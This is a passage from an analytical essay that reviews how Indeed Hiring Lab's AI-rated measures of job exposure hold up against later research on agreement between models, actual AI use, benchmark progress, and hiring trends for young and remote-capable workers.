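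The physical ratings offer a rough check on how much the change of models affected the results, because better chatbots don't make wound care any less physical. GPT-4o rated physical presence "essential" or "highly necessary" for 54% of skills, and the 2025 models did so for 49%. That drop presumably comes from the change of models, and it is much smaller than the rise in problem solving. This suggests that the change of models doesn't explain the whole rise, though a model could rate physical work consistently and still overstate its own problem-solving ability more than GPT-4o did. Running GPT-4o again alongside the newer models could have narrowed this down, but Hiring Lab doesn't report doing so.

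### No 2026 edition so far

The first three reports all appeared in September, but there doesn't seem to be a fourth in 2026. Indeed's *Thought Leadership* page doesn't list one, although it shows only a selection of the company's work. In August, Indeed Hiring Lab published exposure scores for 386 metropolitan areas. Sellers (2026), in *The U.S. metros where AI could reshape work the most, ranked*, names An Nguyen and Laura Ullrich as the analysts.

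Hiring Lab calculated local exposure scores by weighting each sector's share of hybrid and full skills, taken from the 2025 report, by the sector's share of local postings over the 12 months to May 2026. San Jose had the highest score at 59, followed by Seattle at 57 and Washington, D.C., at 54. The average was 44, and the lowest scores, in Homosassa Springs, Florida, and Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, were about 40. The scores use new postings but no new ratings of AI. They also assume that a sector has the same exposure everywhere, so a software job counts equally in San Jose and Gettysburg.

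In May 2026, Burleigh (2026) still used the 2025 ratings to describe current AI in *Indeed chief economist says the sectors most exposed to AI are seeing*. The article cited the 26% and 54% figures and reported that AI could "currently" perform fewer than 1% of work skills without human involvement. The models behind those figures were about a year old by then.

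## What later research and events show about the ratings

No outside study seems to have tested Hiring Lab's scores directly, but researchers have tested similar ones. They have most often tested those of Eloundou and colleagues, which also date from 2023 and include a version rated by GPT-4.

### Would another model have given the same answer?

In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from three companies the same questions. The models estimated how likely generative AI was to cut the time a work activity takes by at least a quarter, for 44 activities in each of 25 occupation groups (1,100 combinations). The researchers then weighted these estimates by how important British workers said each activity was in their jobs.

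The models ranked jobs by exposure in similar orders. The rank correlations between pairs of models ran from 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the share of British jobs rated as highly exposed, with a score above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from under 0.1% to 38% depending on the model.

Hiring Lab's 19.8% is also a share of jobs above a cutoff. A model that used the word "good" slightly more or less often than GPT-4 could have put far more or far fewer jobs in the high group. The cutoff matters too. When Henseke and colleagues required a time saving of a half instead of a quarter, the share of jobs above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, while the order of the jobs barely changed. The scales differ, so the British range isn't an error margin for the 19.8%, but it makes it hard to treat "one in five" as a fact about the labor market rather than a result of using GPT-4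 and an 80% threshold.

The ranking has better support. Information technology professionals came second among 78 British occupations and no lower than 12th under any of the nine models, while basic storage, factory and construction jobs came last. Both results fit Hering's chart. Her ranking is probably less stable than the British one, because a single rating for technology decided most of the score for software development. Each British score averages ratings for dozens of activities, so one odd rating has little effect.

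Other comparisons between models give mixed results. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of Chinese job ads, used 14 models to rate exposure and found a reliability of 0.81 for a single model, where 1 is perfect agreement. But *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) cites a test by Yin, Vu and Persico in which three models applied Eloundou and colleagues' definitions. The models agreed on only 57% to 73% of task labels, and their average exposure scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.51.

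### Desk work, manual work and actual use

Correlations between exposure measures can also overstate their agreement, because nearly all the measures rate manual work lowest. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink measured how feasible it is to train AI on each of 17,951 tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices a task and gets feedback on its results. They gave physical tasks a score of zero. Across occupations, their index correlated at 0.91 with the GPT-4 version of Eloundou and colleagues' scores. When they removed physical tasks from both, that correlation fell to 0.38, and the correlation with the human-rated version was slightly negative.

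Some of that disagreement is expected, because trainability and exposure are different. A chatbot can speed up an essayist's work even if nobody can write an automatic test for a good essay. Still, two measures can evidently correlate at 0.9 largely because both put jobs such as dishwashing at the bottom. This weakens the robustness check in which Hiring Lab found its results "broadly consistent" with other studies.

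Records of what people use AI for are a better test because they don't depend on a model's rating of its own abilities. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) compared exposure scores with use of Anthropic's Claude. Across occupations, Eloundou and colleagues' scores had a correlation of 0.64 with Claude use. But among tasks rated at least partly exposed, the scores were barely better than chance at identifying the ones people used Claude for. Scores from seven newer models did better, but not by much.

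Surveys of workers also support the broad ranking. Henseke and colleagues estimated that in the most exposed fifth of jobs, the share of British workers using AI at work rose from 31% in late 2023 to 47% in the first half of 2024. In the least exposed fifth, it stayed below 10%.

Hering's division between desk work and manual work is therefore probably right, but her ranking within desk work is much less reliable. Legal work, for example, fell from fifth to 19th in Hiring Lab's own 2025 ranking, but Mouchel and colleagues gave legal occupations a higher average score, 0.60 compared with 0.49 in the 2023 scores. The score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

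### Credit for software that doesn't exist yet

The version of Eloundou and colleagues' scores that most researchers use gives half credit to tasks that a chatbot could speed up only with extra software, such as a connection to a hospital's records. Mouchel and colleagues varied that credit and counted the US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5, using both the 2023 scores and their own index, which they had calibrated to Claude use:

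| Credit for tasks that need more software or image capabilities | 2023 scores | 2026 index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

The 2026 index finds more exposed workers than the 2023 scores in the first row and fewer in the other two, so this choice affects even the direction of the difference. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the choice, which seems right because the best choice depends on the purpose. Someone planning retraining for the next decade should give more weight to unbuilt software than someone who wants to know what AI can do this year.

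Hiring Lab's four-point scale doesn't separate what a chatbot can do alone from what it could do with extra software. GPT-4's "excellent" rating of its own finance skills may describe a chatbot answering questions or a system with access to a company's accounts, and the 19.8% figure could change a good deal depending on which.

### How far AI has moved since 2023

*AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes Eloundou and colleagues' scores as a measure of what a language model could do in early 2023, and warns that people keep reusing them without mentioning the date. GPT-4's ratings for Hiring Lab have the same problem. Several of Hering's remarks about the limits of AI were out of date within two years.

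Hering wrote that AI could produce a line of code but not place it within a larger architecture. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites SWE-bench, a test built from real problems in existing software projects. AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. To pass, a system has to work out where a change belongs in someone else's code, which is much of what Hering thought AI couldn't do. The test doesn't show whether AI can design a large system from scratch.

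Hering also listed advanced reasoning among AI's weaknesses and expected AI to remain "only decent (at best)" at most tasks. On a 2025 test of economically valuable work, AI systems matched or beat industry professionals up to 47% of the time. By 2026, Mouchel and colleagues took it for granted that a leading chatbot can reason, plan, browse the web and work in ordinary office software.

These gains mostly raise the exposure of jobs that already scored high. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found computer and mathematical occupations the most suitable for reinforcement learning, with an average score of 56 out of 100, and construction the least, at 8. Code is good training material because it is easy to check automatically. The exceptions are jobs such as power plant operator and railroad conductor, which exposure measures built around chatbots tend to miss because the work involves little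 text but plenty of instrument readings and clear outcomes.

Asking a newer model to repeat the 2023 ratings might not reveal this progress, because ratings can fall while AI improves. In the British study, average exposure fell from 0.40 to 0.29 over three generations of Google's models, while OpenAI's models went from 0.35 to 0.46 and back to 0.35. Those models were rating exposure to generative AI in general, not to their own abilities, so the comparison with Hiring Lab is loose. But the results are another reason for caution about the rise in ratings that Hering and Rojas attributed to "genuine gains" in 2025.

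Driving is different, because Hering expressly left other kinds of AI out of the measure. Waymo's cars were already carrying paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix and San Francisco when her report came out, and the company has since expanded to more cities. These cars don't contradict GPT-4's "poor" rating for vehicle operation, because a chatbot doesn't steer them. But if the researchers had counted driverless cars and rated vehicle operation "good", that skill family's 59% share would have raised the driving score from 29% to 88%, making the least exposed occupation group highly exposed.

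A high score wouldn't have meant that driving jobs were about to disappear. Many driving jobs involve trucks and deliveries rather than taxis. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarizes a survey of firms in four countries that found a relatively large gap between the current use of autonomous vehicles and the use firms expected within three years.

### Did exposed jobs lose hiring?

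In September 2023, McGlauflin and Abrams suggested that a 58% fall in software engineering postings between August 2022 and August 2023 might be an early effect of AI. The timing makes it doubtful that AI was the main cause. ChatGPT came out three months into that period, and GPT-4 was available for only the last five months. Interest rates had been rising since March 2022, and a change to US tax law that year stopped companies from immediately deducting the full cost of software development. AI may have contributed toward the end, but the figures compare only the two Augusts, so they don't show when postings fell.

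The best-known evidence for a later effect comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who used ADP payroll records and grouped occupations mainly by Eloundou and colleagues' scores, not Hiring Lab's. After controlling for shocks to individual firms, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to the least exposed by September 2025. Older workers showed no comparable decline.

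The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) leads with a 19% shortfall in young workers' employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Since November 2022, their employment had fallen about 11% in those occupations, to 89% of its starting level, and grown about 10% in the rest, to 110%; 89 is 19% less than 110. This measure is simpler than the one behind the earlier 16% figure, so the difference between the two figures isn't a trend. But the shortfall did grow by the simpler measure, from 15% in July 2025. It comes from reduced hiring rather than more departures, and it remains when the researchers leave out computer occupations.

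The researchers don't claim that AI caused the gap, and their own checks give reasons for doubt. In their main sample, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth falls from 18% to 9% when they control for the share of college graduates in each occupation. That could mean that something else hurt educated young workers, or that AI is best at the things people learn in college. In a national survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was about 2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 in the payroll data.

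*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports the decline its title describes, and the payroll data partly support it. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and then lost ground. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that these occupations were roughly back to their earlier relative position by November 2022. The end of a boom can explain the decline up to that point, but not why young workers' employment in those occupations then kept falling behind for more than three years.

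Other studies find little or no effect. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between AI exposure and changes in total employment. A large problem for young workers could still easily be missed in that total, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up only about 7% of the Stanford lab's payroll sample. Among workers of all ages in that sample, employment grew 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed.

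In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates, a vulnerable group, in the summer of 2026. This held whether the comparison was with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching added nearly two percentage points to the rate but didn't change the conclusion. This finding is harder to reconcile with the payroll results, but both could be right, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a shop instead isn't unemployed, even though an exposed occupation has hired one fewer person.

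### Remote work as a rival explanation

The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly jobs that people can do from home, which is the most serious challenge to the view that AI has reduced junior hiring. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.77 between AI exposure and suitability for remote work, with software developers near the top on both measures. Remote work could reduce junior hiring by itself, because new workers are harder to supervise and learn less when they work apart from their colleagues.

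To separate the effect of AI exposure from that of remote work, the researchers used records of 243 million hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. AI exposure and suitability for remote work each predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires when considered alone. An occupation two standard deviations higher on either measure had a drop of about five percentage points by 2025. When the researchers put both measures into the same model, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* emphasizes that the relative decline in junior hiring started in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, which also fits this result.

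When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried the same approach on their payroll data, controlling for remote work reduced their 18% decline only to 15%. They also found slower growth for young workers in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. This is probably their best evidence against the remote-work explanation, because exposed jobs can usually be done from home and these can't. The question isn't settled, but they suggest that the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job ads instead of payrolls, and defined junior workers by role instead of age.

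The British vacancy data come closest to a test that Hiring Lab could run on its own postings. Henseke and colleagues found that new job ads fell in more exposed occupations relative to others after 2022, by about 8% for every 30 percentile points of exposure. The decline appeared with all nine models' ratings. When the researchers allowed for separate changes in occupations suited to remote work, the average effect became indistinguishable from zero. With seven of the models' ratings, exposed occupations then appeared to have gained ads, while the other two gave slightly negative estimates. One of those two was GPT-4o, the model Hiring Lab used in 2024. A researcher with only one model's ratings could have reported a clear increase or no effect, depending on the model.

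The same difficulty would affect Hiring Lab's scores, the 2025 index more than the 2023 scores, because physical presence is one of the two ratings that determine a skill's category in that index.
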